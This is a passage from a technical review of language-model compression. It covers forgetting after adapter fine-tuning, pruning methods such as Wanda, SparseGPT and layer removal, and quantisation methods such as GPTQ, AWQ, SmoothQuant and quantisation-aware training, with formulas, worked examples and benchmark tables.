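| OFT | 71.8% | 0.037 | 39.0% | 54.4% | 0.025 |
| PiSSA | 70.3% | 0.065 | 40.5% | 53.9% | 0.043 |
| MiLoRA | 70.7% | 0.094 | 37.8% | 54.1% | 0.023 |
| HRA | 71.0% | 0.099 | 35.6% | 55.6% | 0.015 |

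The task scores are close, and many of the differences are no larger than the variation between seeds, but the differences in forgetting are much larger. OFT caused the least forgetting after fine-tuning on maths, but more than twice as much as LoRA after fine-tuning on code. Across 12 settings, four of them with an image-generation model, LoRA caused the least forgetting in nine. DoRA had a higher average score than LoRA in 10 of 14 comparisons, usually with a little more forgetting. PiSSA caused the most forgetting in every complete language-model comparison where all six methods had the same learning rate and a similar number of parameters.

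The learning rate affected forgetting at least as much as the method did. For Qwen2.5-7B, the smallest LoRA adapter scored best on maths at a learning rate of 0.001, and the next size up scored best at 0.00001. Their accuracies were almost equal, at 83.1% and 83.2%, but the smaller adapter caused about 12 times as much forgetting (0.024 nats against 0.002). Someone who picks a learning rate by task accuracy alone can therefore lose a lot of general ability without noticing.

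Li and colleagues also questioned the idea behind OFT, which guarantees that fine-tuning preserves the singular values of the weights. Ordinary LoRA, DoRA and PiSSA changed the singular values of Llama-3.1-8B very little, even though these methods do not constrain them. Restoring the original singular values after training changed accuracy by at most one point for all six methods.

The directions matter more. Li and colleagues found that, for every method, restoring the strongest original directions in the trained models reduced forgetting more than restoring weaker ones. This fits with the damage Shuttleworth and colleagues traced to strong intruders, and may explain why PiSSA, which trains the strongest original directions, forgets so much. But restoring those directions also removed nearly everything PiSSA had learned, and it lowered LoRA's maths accuracy by 27 points on Llama-3.1-8B,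 though by only one point on Qwen2.5-7B. Weakening a single intruder is a much smaller change than restoring a whole group of directions, which may be why it reduced accuracy so little.

On balance, Li and colleagues' evidence is stronger than Huang and colleagues', because Li's team tuned and repeated every method. However, the two teams measured forgetting differently, and a small rise in average log loss can hide the loss of a particular skill. Huang and colleagues tested such skills directly, but with a context of only 1,024 tokens, so a model that had learned to write long solutions may have run out of room before answering. OFT could still protect some abilities better than LoRA, but testing this would require tuned learning rates and several runs.

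### How papers on new methods compare them

The problems with these comparisons are common. Li and colleagues checked whether each of 64 papers that introduced methods now in Hugging Face's PEFT library documented four controls in at least one of its main comparisons.

| Control | Papers that documented it | Papers that clearly lacked it | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated training runs for both methods, with the variation between them | 9 | 5 | 50 |
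| At least three learning rates for each method, chosen on separate data | 7 | 4 | 53 |
| The list or range of learning rates tried | 13 | 0 | 51 |
| Comparable training data, adapted layers and number of parameters | 25 | 10 | 29 |

None of the papers documented all four controls in the same comparison. Most entries are unclear, so some researchers may have used these controls without reporting them. Li and colleagues used AI tools to help review the papers and warn that such reviews can share the same mistakes. The library's methods also aren't a random sample of PEFT research.

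Lee and colleagues examined a different set of 64 papers, all on LoRA variants, and found that 46 used a fixed learning rate. Only one paper tuned the learning rate, batch size and rank. Li and colleagues argue that tuning every method and repeating runs should be standard, since supervised fine-tuning with a small adapter takes little compute compared with pretraining or reinforcement learning.

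## Pruning: removing weights, neurons and layers

Adapters leave the base model at its full size, whereas pruning shrinks a trained model by removing the parts judged least important. Removing individual weights harms the model's abilities least but brings little or no benefit on standard hardware. Removing whole neurons or layers makes the model faster on any machine but usually harms its abilities more.

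### What the hardware can exploit

Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero anywhere in a matrix, without changing the matrix's shape. GPUs multiply matrices in fixed blocks, and multiplying by zero takes as long as any other multiplication. Software could skip the zeros, but at 50% zeros, finding the remaining weights usually takes longer than the multiplications it avoids. When von Rad and colleagues zeroed half the weights of Llama-3.1-8B this way, throughput rose by only 2%.

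Setting weights to zero doesn't save disk space unless the file stores only the remaining weights and their positions. The simplest way to record the positions is a bitmask, with one bit per position. If half of the 16-bit weights are zero, the file then uses an average of 9 bits per position instead of 16, with 8 for the weights and 1 for the mask.

Pruning saves less memory when a model is already quantised. Frantar and Alistarh (2023), in *SparseGPT*, point out that a half-pruned 4-bit model needs an average of 3 bits per position, 2 for the remaining weights and 1 to mark which weights were removed. An unpruned 3-bit model needs the same amount. In their tests on OPT-175B, a 175-billion-weight model from Meta, the half-pruned 4-bit version had a slightly better perplexity than the 3-bit one (8.29 against 8.68).

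Semi-structured pruning puts the zeros in a regular pattern, usually 2:4, in which two of every four neighbouring weights in a row are zero. There are only six ways to place two zeros in four positions, so a short code can describe each group, and the chip can pass just the two matching inputs to its multipliers. NVIDIA GPUs have supported the 2:4 pattern since the Ampere generation. The pattern halves the number of multiplications, so it can at most double the speed.

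Measured gains are lower. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that 2:4 pruning made the matrix multiplications about 1.6 times as fast but the whole LLaMA-7B model only 1.24 times as fast. Von Rad and colleagues measured their 70% whole-model gain on newer GPUs, in a test where the model read 1,024 tokens and wrote only 16, a workload that is mostly arithmetic. Generating long answers for a single user may speed up less, because reading the weights from memory then limits the speed, and their pruned files still contained the zeros. They saw speed-ups only when they pruned with a tool that saves weights in a format their serving software can use.

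Structured pruning removes whole neurons, attention heads or layers. For example, deleting a neuron from the feed-forward part of a Llama model removes one row from each of the two widening matrices and one column from the narrowing matrix. The result is an ordinary model with smaller matrices.

| What the engineer removes | What it takes to gain speed | Smaller file? |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered weights | Software or chips that skip irregular zeros, which standard GPU software does not | Only in a special format |
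| Two of every four weights | A GPU that supports the pattern, and a matching file format | Only in a special format |
| Neurons, heads or layers | Nothing special | Yes |

### Why the smallest weights are the wrong ones to remove

Magnitude pruning, the oldest method, removes the weights closest to zero. Image models can often lose half their weights this way with little damage, but language models can't. Frantar and Alistarh found that OPT-175B tolerated the removal of about 10% of its weights and collapsed beyond 30%. With half removed, its perplexity rose from 8.35 to about 43,000.

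Magnitude pruning fails because a weight's effect depends on the input it multiplies as well as on its own size. In language models with more than about 6 billion weights, a few entries of the vectors that pass between layers are about 100 times larger than the rest, and the model's predictions get much worse without them. A tiny weight that multiplies one of these entries can matter more than a large weight that multiplies an ordinary one.

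Sun and colleagues' method, Wanda, therefore multiplies the size of each weight by the size of its input:

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2$$

Here W_ij is the weight that connects input j to output i. X_j lists the values that input j takes over a small sample of text (the calibration data), and its norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. Suppose an output has one weight of 0.5 with an input norm of 0.2, and another of 0.1 with an input norm of 4. Their scores are 0.1 and 0.4. Magnitude pruning would remove the second weight, while Wanda removes the first because it contributes only a quarter as much to the output, despite being five times as large.

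Wanda ranks the weights of each output separately, sets the lowest-scoring half to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. For the 2:4 pattern, it ranks weights within each group of four. Sun and colleagues calibrated with 128 passages of web text, and pruning raised LLaMA-7B's perplexity from 5.68 to 7.26. A single passage worked nearly as well, giving a perplexity of 7.66. Von Rad and colleagues pruned Llama-3.1-8B with Wanda in 41 seconds.

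One of Sun and colleagues' experiments supports the explanation that magnitude pruning fails because it ignores the inputs. They removed half of LLaMA-7B's weights by magnitude. Ranking all the weights in a matrix together gave a perplexity of 17.29, while ranking each weight only against those that share its input gave 8.86. Weights that share an input multiply the same numbers, so comparing their magnitudes is fair.

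### Adjusting the weights that remain

SparseGPT also changes the remaining weights to make up for the ones it removes. This is possible because inputs are correlated. If two inputs tend to rise and fall together, a larger weight on one can partly replace the weight on the other.

Let X hold the inputs from the calibration text, and let H = XXᵀ, which records how strongly each pair of inputs varies together. If the program removes weight m from a row w, the best adjustment to the row and the error that remains are

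$$\delta = -\frac{w_m}{[H^{-1}]_{mm}}\,H^{-1}_{:,m}, \qquad \varepsilon = \frac{w_m^2}{[H^{-1}]_{mm}}$$

For example, an output is y = 0.3x₁ + 0.5x₂, where each input has an average square of 1 and the average of x₁x₂ is 0.8. Setting the first weight to zero and leaving the second unchanged gives an average squared error of 0.09. The formula also raises the second weight from 0.5 to 0.74, which reduces the error to 0.032.

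The formula comes from a 1993 method called Optimal Brain Surgeon. Using it exactly on a large model would take far too long, because each row loses different weights and so needs its own matrix inverse. SparseGPT goes through the columns from left to right, and when it removes a weight, it adjusts only the weights in later columns. All the rows can then share one sequence of inverses, which cuts the work by a factor of roughly the model's width. SparseGPT uses ε to choose which weights to remove in one block of 128 columns at a time, so its choices take earlier adjustments into account. Frantar and Alistarh used it to prune a model with 175 billion weights in about four hours on one GPU.

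Wanda is a simplified version of this. If H contains only the size of each input, without correlations between inputs, ε is the square of Wanda's score. Sun and colleagues found that the simplification made little difference to perplexity on LLaMA-7B, where SparseGPT reached 7.22 and Wanda 7.26.

### Pruned models lose more on newer tests

In 2023, two studies removed half the weights of very large models with little or no loss on the measures used. Frantar and Alistarh pruned OPT-175B and measured a perplexity of 8.21, slightly better than before. Sun and colleagues' half-pruned LLaMA-65B averaged 66.7% on seven multiple-choice tests, against 67.0% for the original. The much smaller LLaMA-7B fell from 60.0% to 54.2%, even though the tests did not require long answers.

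In 2026, Von Rad and colleagues ran the same two algorithms on newer and smaller models. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, after they removed half the weights.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 76.8% | 86.7% |
| Wanda, scattered | 19.5% | 75.8% |
| SparseGPT, scattered | 36.9% | 74.9% |
| Wanda, 2:4 | 4.4% | 39.4% |
| SparseGPT, 2:4 | 9.3% | 41.9% |

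SparseGPT's adjustments nearly doubled the score compared with Wanda on Llama but made almost no difference on Qwen. The 2:4 pattern, the one GPUs can speed up, hurt both models far more than scattered zeros did.

Sun and colleagues found that LLaMA-65B with half its weights set to zero in no fixed pattern scored higher than the unpruned LLaMA-30B (66.7% against 65.4%), but with the 2:4 pattern it scored only 62.8%. Anyone who wanted the speed would have done better to run the smaller model. A compromise is to leave some layers unpruned. Frantar and Alistarh applied 2:4 to two-thirds of the layers of two models of about 175 billion weights and got the best accuracy by leaving the last third unpruned.

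Models differ widely in how much pruning they can withstand. *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression* removed 30% of the weights by magnitude from 12 public models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights, and the changes in log loss differed by a factor of about 100. In the small Pythia research models, the loss rose steeply once more than 20% of the weights were removed. Wanda did much less damage in the same study, changing the loss by at most 0.06 nats on two Pythia models with 1 and 1.4 billion weights. Engineers therefore have to test each pruned model rather than rely on another model's results.

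### Deleting neurons, rows and columns

In *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice*, Sreenivas, Muralidharan and colleagues (2024) describe how NVIDIA made two small "Minitron" models from Llama-3.1-8B. To make one of them narrower, they ran 1,024 text samples through the original model, ranked its neurons and vector entries by the size of their activations, and deleted the lowest-ranked ones. The vector between layers shrank from 4,096 entries to 3,072, and the widened vector in the feed-forward part from 14,336 to 9,216, so each feed-forward matrix kept 48% of its weights. They kept all 32 layers and all the attention heads, which left 4.5 billion weights.

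Deleting an entry of the vector between layers affects the whole model, because every layer reads from that vector and writes to it. *SliceGPT* (2024) first rotates the vectors so that most of their variation falls on a few entries, and then deletes the others. The rotation itself changes nothing, because for any rotation Q,

$$Wx = (WQ)(Q^{\top}x)$$

With SliceGPT, only the deletion damages the model. *A Survey on Model Compression for Large Language Models* reports that cutting Llama-2-70B by 30% with SliceGPT gave a speed-up of 1.87× and raised perplexity by 1.73. That is a large rise, since the original model's perplexity was 3.12 in Sun and colleagues' tests.

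Removing whole neurons also degrades small models. In *A Systematic Study of Compression Ordering for Large Language Models*, Chhawri, Mahadik and Rooj (2025) deleted 30% of the feed-forward neurons in a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion weights. Its perplexity rose from 3.4 to 5.1, and an AI judge's score for the quality of its answers fell from 0.83 to 0.65.

### Removing layers

Each layer adds a change to the vector it receives. Deleting a layer removes that change but leaves the vector in a format the next layer can still use. This is why a model can keep working without some of its layers, and why some researchers remove the ones that change the vector least. They measure the change with a score called Block Influence, which compares the vector's direction before and after each layer.

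Scoring layers one at a time can lead to poor choices of which to remove. Sreenivas and colleagues removed 16 of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers. Picking the layers individually reduced accuracy on Winogrande, a common-sense test with two options per question, to 50%, the same as guessing. Removing layers 16 to 31 as a block left it at 59.5%, although some non-contiguous selections had given a lower log loss. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024) had also argued for removing a contiguous block.

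Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Structural Scalpel*, let gradient descent find the block. They put a gate m between 0 and 1 on every layer f:

$$o_i = m_i\,f_i(o_{i-1}) + (1-m_i)\,o_{i-1}$$

When the gate m is 1, the layer works normally, and when m is 0, the vector o passes through unchanged. The gates form a smooth window that is close to 0 over a fixed number of neighbouring layers and close to 1 elsewhere. Training moves the window to where the gated model's predictions differ least from the original's. On three Llama models, the window ended up in the middle-to-late layers. Removing 30% of the layers made the models 1.24 to 1.41 times as fast, compared with a theoretical limit of 1.43.

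Lu and colleagues then retrain only the two layers on either side of the gap left by pruning. On Llama-2-7B, this gave an average accuracy of 47.5%, compared with 43.2% for LoRA. However, the two layers had 36 times as many trained parameters as the LoRA adapter, so the gain may not come from the choice of layers.

The comparisons with rival methods are unreliable because the scores for one method on Llama-3-70B match those for a different method on Llama-3.1-8B to two decimal places on all seven shared tests. Four more pairs of rows match in the same way. All the tests were multiple-choice.

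*The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) examined whether a model's "effective depth", measured as a share of its layers, predicts how many layers can be removed before perplexity rises substantially. Among eight models, those with a lower share could lose more layers, but the link weakened after adjusting for the models' different numbers of layers, so this evidence is only suggestive. The measure did worse than Block Influence at choosing which layers to remove.

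### Training the pruned model

Further training can recover some of the accuracy lost to pruning. Sun and colleagues continued pretraining LLaMA-7B on web text with half its weights pruned and the zeros kept fixed. Average accuracy rose from 54.2% to 56.5% with a small LoRA adapter (12 hours on one GPU) and to 58.2% with full fine-tuning (three days on four GPUs), against 60.0% before pruning. Merging the LoRA adapter into the weights would fill in the zeros that pruning created, because the adapter's update BA has few or no zeros.

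Training works better when the original model provides the targets. This is distillation, with the original as the teacher and the pruned model as the student. Sreenivas and colleagues minimised the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' predictions:

$$L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v} p_t(v)\,\log\frac{p_t(v)}{q_t(v)}$$

Here p_t(v) and q_t(v) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token v at position t, and the loss is zero when they agree everywhere. Ordinary training uses only the token that came next. Suppose the teacher gives "mat" a probability of 0.5 and "floor" 0.3, and the text continues with "mat". Distillation also trains the student to give "floor" a probability close to 0.3. Sreenivas and colleagues found that this loss worked better than ordinary training, and that starting from a carefully pruned model worked better than starting from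 random weights. Chhawri and colleagues mixed the two losses, with a 70% weight on ordinary training and 30% on imitating a teacher.

Llama-3.1-8B's training data are private, and the model was a poor teacher on NVIDIA's own text. Sreenivas and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the teacher on about 100 billion tokens of that text before distilling each pruned model on 94 billion tokens. They describe this as a 150-fold reduction from the 15 trillion tokens Meta used to pretrain Llama-3.1-8B, but the reduction is closer to 77-fold if the teacher's fine-tuning is included.

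Repairing a pruned model this way still takes a great deal of computing. The training ran on 32 servers, which von Rad and colleagues take to mean about 256 GPUs. They estimate that it took 120 hours for the narrower model and 140 for the shallower one, or roughly 31,000 to 36,000 GPU-hours. The estimate depends on an assumed training speed, and the range of speeds they considered plausible gives 14,000 to 46,000 GPU-hours. The method is therefore realistic mainly for companies that will serve the model to many users. Others have copied the approach, and *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) applies it to a Polish language model.

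Low-Rank Clone, from *A Token is Worth over 1,000 Tokens* (2025), needs far less training text. It uses "soft pruning", which learns how to compress the original model's matrices into smaller ones during distillation instead of deleting rows and columns beforehand. Von Rad and colleagues tested a version of Qwen2.5-7B that was 43% smaller and had been trained on 20 billion tokens. It kept 92% of the original's score on knowledge tests, but its score on the competition problems in MATH-500 fell from 75.6% to 15.8%. Qwen2.5-7B with half its weights pruned by Wanda scored 42.6% on the same problems without further training, although the scattered zeros don't make it faster.

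A form of distillation that needs less compute can run on one GPU. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed a quarter of a model's layers, had the original model write answers to a set of prompts, and fine-tuned the pruned model on those answers. For Llama-3.1-8B, this recovered about 90% of the original's score on multiple-choice tests, 26 points more than fine-tuning on the dataset's own answers. On tests that require writing a solution or a program, it recovered only 63%.

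### Why depth and width pruning fail differently

NVIDIA's second model is the same size as its narrower one, but it keeps the full width and has 16 layers instead of 32. Both went through the same distillation, so the comparison is fairly clean.

| | Original | Narrower | Shallower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 32 | 32 | 16 |
| Weights | 8.0 billion | 4.5 billion | 4.5 billion |
| MMLU (knowledge questions) | 65.3% | 60.5% | 58.7% |
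| GSM8K (maths) | 48.6% | 41.2% | 16.8% |
| GSM8K after instruction tuning | 83.8% | 79.8% | 71.1% |
| Speed | 1× | 1.8× | 2.7× |

The two models are nearly equal in knowledge, but the shallower one is much worse at maths. This is plausibly because layers work in sequence, and each can use only the results of earlier layers. To answer "What is (7 + 5) − 6?" in one go, a model probably has to compute 12 in one layer and subtract 6 in a later one. A shallower model has fewer steps available for each token, while a narrower one keeps all its steps but has less capacity in each, which seems to make it slightly worse at everything.

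Shrestha and colleagues' experiments fit this explanation. They removed one layer at a time from three models of 7 to 8 billion weights. Scores for summarising news articles barely changed in most cases, but removing certain layers made accuracy on maths or programming problems collapse. They then gave the models 200 simple sums like the one above and checked only the first token of the answer, so errors could not come from long reasoning. Removing layers near the middle of Llama-3.1-8B still caused many more wrong answers. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing layer 23 caused a sharp rise in programs with unbalanced brackets. The text often stayed fluent, so a quick look at a pruned model's output can miss these failures.

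Retraining does not easily restore these skills. Shrestha and colleagues fully fine-tuned their pruned models on GSM8K's own training problems, using solutions from the original models. Llama-3.1-8B, which pruning had cut from 79.3% to 0.9%, recovered only to 51.5%. Qwen2.5-7B reached 65.2%, compared with 89.4% originally, and Mistral-7B reached 11.3%, compared with 46.1%. Adding reinforcement learning to the less compute-intensive one-GPU repair helped little. They don't claim that full recovery is impossible, and NVIDIA's shallower model reached 71.1% after instruction tuning that included maths.

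Part of the gap between NVIDIA's two models may come from how they were trained. The earlier Minitron study, *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024), recommends that a student with far fewer layers also imitate the teacher's internal activations. Sreenivas and colleagues had both models imitate only the teacher's final predictions, which could have disadvantaged the shallower one. Von Rad and colleagues attribute the gap to the loss of depth itself, but their supporting experiment removed scattered weights from parts of the model, not whole layers, so it does not test that explanation.

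Von Rad and colleagues also report much larger losses, with GSM8K scores falling from 76.8% for the original model to 51.6% for the narrower one and 30.0% for the shallower one. But NVIDIA released both pruned models without instruction tuning, and the original here appears to be the instruction-tuned Llama, so much of the difference probably comes from instruction tuning rather than pruning.

For maths or code, narrowing a model is the safer choice. Shrestha and colleagues found that removing only a few layers also preserves most of these abilities, but speeds the model up only modestly. Removing many layers makes more sense for simpler tasks such as classification, where the extra speed matters more. Removing half the layers also halves the key-value cache. NVIDIA's narrower model kept all its attention heads, so its cache is as large as the original's.

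## Quantisation and low-rank factorisation: storing the same weights in less space

Unlike pruning, which removes weights, quantisation keeps them all but stores each with fewer bits. Low-rank factorisation replaces a weight matrix with two smaller ones. Quantisation is more common because going from 16 bits to 4 cuts a model to about a quarter of its size, often with little loss of accuracy. Its main weakness is that one unusually large number can make the rounding of its neighbours less accurate.

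### Scale, levels and rounding

A 4-bit code can represent only 16 different values, or levels. To quantise a group of weights, a program picks a step size, divides each weight by it, rounds the result to a whole number and stores that number. The file also stores the step size, or scale, once for the whole group. At run time, the software multiplies the whole number by the scale to get an approximate weight back. Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *SmoothQuant*, set the scale from the largest weight in the group, where b is the number of bits:

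$$\Delta = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{b-1}-1}, \qquad \hat{w} = \Delta \cdot \mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right)$$

In symmetric 4-bit quantisation, the step size is the largest absolute weight in a group divided by 7. If that weight is 0.7, the step is 0.1, and rounding changes each weight by at most 0.05. Adding a single weight of 2.1 to the group increases the step to 0.3, and every weight with a magnitude below 0.15 becomes zero.

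| Original weight | Rounded in steps of 0.1 | Rounded in steps of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.10 | not in the group | 2.1 |
| 0.70 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| −0.34 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| 0.14 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.08 | 0.1 | 0 |

An outlier enlarges the step only for the weights that share its scale, so smaller groups limit the damage. A matrix can have a single scale, one for each row (per-channel scales), or one for each run of 32 to 128 neighbouring weights in a row (grouped scales). More scales take more space. A 32-bit scale for every 64 weights adds half a bit per weight, which makes a 4-bit model an eighth larger.

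The effect of group size depends on the number of bits. *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression* applied plain rounding to small Pythia models. With per-channel scales, the log loss rose sharply at 3 bits but little at 4 bits or more. With grouped scales, larger groups worsened maths performance at 3 bits but made almost no difference at 4 or 5.

Some newer formats space the levels unevenly, using tiny floating-point numbers with the values 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 and ±6. These are closest together near zero, where most weights lie. In the group with the outlier, the scale would be 2.1 / 6 = 0.35 and the smallest non-zero level 0.175, so the weight of 0.14 would be rounded to 0.175 instead of zero. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) describe three formats that current serving software can run in *QATFactory*.

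| Format | Weights per group | Scale | Bits per weight, including scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVFP4 | 16 | 8 bits per group, plus one 32-bit scale per matrix | 4.50 |
| MXFP4 | 32 | A power of two | 4.25 |
| Q4_K | 32 | 6-bit scale and offset, in blocks of 256 weights | 4.50 |

MXFP4 takes less space but has a coarser choice of scales. The group with the outlier needs a scale of 0.35, but MXFP4 has to use either 0.25, which clips the outlier to 1.5, or 0.5, which spaces all the levels further apart. Q4_K uses evenly spaced levels with an offset, so it can cover a group whose weights are not centred on zero.

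### Rounding the weights only, or the activations too

Weight-only schemes store the weights in 4 bits and keep the activations in 16. The software converts each weight back to 16 bits just before multiplying, so the arithmetic takes no less computation. These schemes are faster because they read fewer bytes from memory, and memory reads usually limit the speed for a single user. *AWQ* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023) reports an average speed-up of 3.2 to 3.3 times over a 16-bit implementation on desktop and mobile GPUs.

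Weight-and-activation quantisation lets the chip use its fast low-precision circuits. The peak speed of NVIDIA's B200 GPU doubles from 16 bits to 8, and doubles again at 4. But rounding adds errors to both the weight and the activation in every multiplication. Activations are harder to round than weights because of the same few outliers that make magnitude pruning fail. If one 8-bit scale has to cover activations 100 times larger than the rest, only two or three of its 256 levels are left for the ordinary ones.

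Xiao and colleagues showed how much this matters on OPT-66B, whose average accuracy on four tests was 69.5% at 16 bits. Rounding the activations to 8 bits with one scale per matrix reduced it to 33.1%. Giving each vector entry its own scale restored it to 69.4%, because the outliers always appear in the same few entries. However, using separate scales is too slow in practice, because it would interrupt the long runs of integer multiplication and addition that make the chip fast.

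Compressing the weights does not necessarily shrink the key-value cache, but engineers can quantise the cache too. *A Survey on Model Compression for Large Language Models* describes KIVI, which stores the cache at 2 bits without retraining, using a separate scale for each channel of the keys and each token of the values.

### How GPTQ, AWQ and SmoothQuant handle outliers

GPTQ leaves the step as it is and makes the rounding errors cancel. Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, round one column of weights at a time and adjust the columns they have not yet rounded. The formula is the one SparseGPT uses for pruning, with the same H and with the rounding error in place of the removed weight:

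$$\delta = -\frac{w_q - \hat{w}_q}{[H^{-1}]_{qq}}\,H^{-1}_{:,q}$$

This example uses the weights 0.14 and 0.08 from the table, with a step of 0.3, and assumes that each input has an average square of 1 and that the product of the two inputs averages 0.8. Plain rounding sets both weights to zero, which gives an average squared error of 0.044 in the output. GPTQ also rounds 0.14 to zero, but then adds 0.8 × 0.14 = 0.112 to the other weight. This raises that weight to 0.192, which rounds to 0.3, and the error falls to 0.019. Both weights end up far from their original values, but the output is closer to the original than with plain rounding. Frantar and colleagues used GPTQ to quantise models with 175 billion weights in about four hours on one GPU.

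AWQ protects the most important weights. Lin and colleagues rounded OPT-6.7B to 3 bits, which raised its perplexity from 10.86 to 23.54. Keeping the 1% of weight columns with the largest inputs at 16 bits reduced it to 11.39. Keeping the 1% with the largest weights instead gave 22.37, no better than choosing columns at random. The size of a weight is also a poor guide to its importance in pruning.

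Mixing 16-bit and 3-bit weights in one matrix is awkward for hardware, so AWQ multiplies the important columns by a factor s before rounding and divides their inputs by s. The product is unchanged except for the rounding error, which is now s times smaller for those weights. In the example, doubling 0.14 gives 0.28, which rounds to 0.3. Halving the input makes the effective weight 0.15, and the largest weight in the group is still 2.1, so the step stays at 0.3. If s is too large, some of the scaled weights exceed the group's original maximum, which increases the step for the whole group. Doubling the important columns of OPT-6.7B gave a perplexity of 11.92, while quadrupling them gave 12.36. AWQ therefore searches for the best factors for each layer, and its final perplexity was 11.39. *A Survey on Model Compression for Large Language Models* describes AWQ as storing the top 1% of weights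 in high precision, an approach Lin and colleagues rejected.

SmoothQuant uses the same multiplication trick to protect activations instead of weights. It divides each entry j of the activations by a factor and multiplies the matching column of weights by the same factor:

$$s_j = \frac{\max|X_j|^{\alpha}}{\max|W_j|^{1-\alpha}}$$

With α = 0.5, an entry whose activations reach 64 and whose weights reach 0.25 gets a factor of 8 / 0.5 = 16. Dividing the activations by 16 and multiplying the weights by 16 brings both maxima to 4, so activations and weights share the quantisation difficulty. Moving all of it to the weights causes large errors in them. On OPT-175B, the 8-bit model needed about half the memory and ran up to 1.5 times as fast.

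Lin and colleagues argue that GPTQ can overfit its calibration text because it fits detailed corrections to that text, whereas AWQ measures only the average size of each input. This is plausible, but GPTQ has beaten AWQ in newer tests, by a wide margin at 3 bits. In the comparison by von Rad and colleagues, all three methods at 4 or 8 bits kept over 97% of Llama-3.1-8B's score on knowledge tests and 81% to 88% of its score on reasoning tests.

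### Training with rounding in the loop

GPTQ, AWQ and SmoothQuant quantise a model after training, whereas quantisation-aware training lets the model adapt to the rounding during training. It keeps every weight in high precision but uses rounded copies in each forward pass, so the loss reflects how the quantised model would behave.

Rounding is a step function, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and cannot guide training. The standard workaround is the straight-through estimator, which computes the gradient at the rounded weight and applies it to a stored high-precision copy. For example, if the step is 0.1 and the high-precision weight is 0.14, the model runs with 0.1. Small updates then move the stored weight to 0.146 and 0.151, which rounds to 0.2. Without the high-precision copy, each update would have been too small to change the rounded weight.

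Most recent work trains the quantised model to match the original's predictions, using the same kind of loss as distillation after pruning. *QUASAR* (Counathe, Athiwaratkun and colleagues, 2026) also improves the rounding. At every training step, it tries several narrower ranges for each group, including ones that clip the outlier, and keeps the range that least distorts the weights with the largest recent gradients. In the example, clipping 2.1 to 0.7 would restore the rounding step of 0.1, but this is worthwhile only if the large weight matters little. The search made each training step 1.4% slower.

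Counathe and colleagues compared the approaches on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with weight-only quantisation. The 16-bit model averaged 41.8% accuracy on six tests of reasoning, coding and long documents.

| Method | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rounding | 38.8% | 18.1% | 1.7% |
| AWQ | 39.7% | 23.3% | 2.0% |
| GPTQ | 40.8% | 34.6% | 2.3% |
| Standard quantisation-aware training | 41.1% | 36.3% | 12.5% |
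| QUASAR | 41.0% | 37.9% | 25.9% |

At 4 bits, training gave almost no improvement over GPTQ, which does not use training. Training mattered at 3 bits and was essential at 2 bits, but even the best 2-bit model scored more than a third lower than the original.

Training also helps when both the weights and the activations use 4 bits. Xu and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-9B, which averaged 71.7% on eight tests at 16 bits. In NVFP4, plain rounding gave 65.4%, GPTQ 63.3% and training 68.9%. In the coarser MXFP4, the same methods gave 44.3%, 56.4% and 66.0%. Rounding the activations during training helped only in MXFP4. In NVFP4, models trained with only the weights rounded did as well or better, although both formats round the activations in use.

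Some of these gaps may be due to chance. Xu and colleagues trained an NVFP4 version of MiniMax M2.7, a model with 230 billion weights, to imitate the 8-bit original. The copy scored 69.1% and the original 66.9%, though a copy should rarely beat its original by two points. Plain rounding lowered that model's score by only 0.3 points, so a large model may not need the extra training. Both research teams include people from Together AI, a company that serves models to customers, and each tested its own method.

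Some damage from quantisation shows up in long answers but not in the usual measures. Counathe and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-9B in NVFP4 on ten harder tests, many with long texts. The GPTQ and QUASAR versions' predictions were about equally close to the original model's, but the GPTQ version averaged 39.4% on the tests and the QUASAR version 55.7%, compared with 60.9% for the 16-bit model. The versions quantised without training often failed to finish long answers.

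Quantisation-aware training does not make training faster. It rounds only in the forward pass and keeps the gradients in high precision, as *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery* (2026) explains. Native low-bit training rounds the gradients too, which speeds up both passes. *Attn-QAT* (2026) gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, a large model trained with 8-bit linear layers. Reinforcement learning is a partial exception, because the model spends much of the time writing answers. Xu and colleagues had a 4-bit version write them, which made training 1.23 times as fast. The resulting model averaged 2.7 points more on five maths tests than one trained at 16 bits and rounded afterwards.

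### Models that developers release in low precision

Several developers release open-weight models that have already been through this training. OpenAI post-trained its gpt-oss models with MXFP4 weights in their mixture-of-experts layers, where each token passes through only a few of many parallel feed-forward blocks. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss* documentation, the 120-billion-weight version runs on one 80 GB GPU, and the company ran all its evaluations in MXFP4. Moonshot AI's *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking* describes 4-bit training for the same kind of layers, which roughly doubles generation speed, and also reports every benchmark at 4 bits. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card lists 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations for a model with 2.8 trillion weights.

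Reporting scores at the released precision is honest, since users get the model that the developer tested. But readers can't tell how much rounding reduced accuracy, because there is no 16-bit score to compare with.

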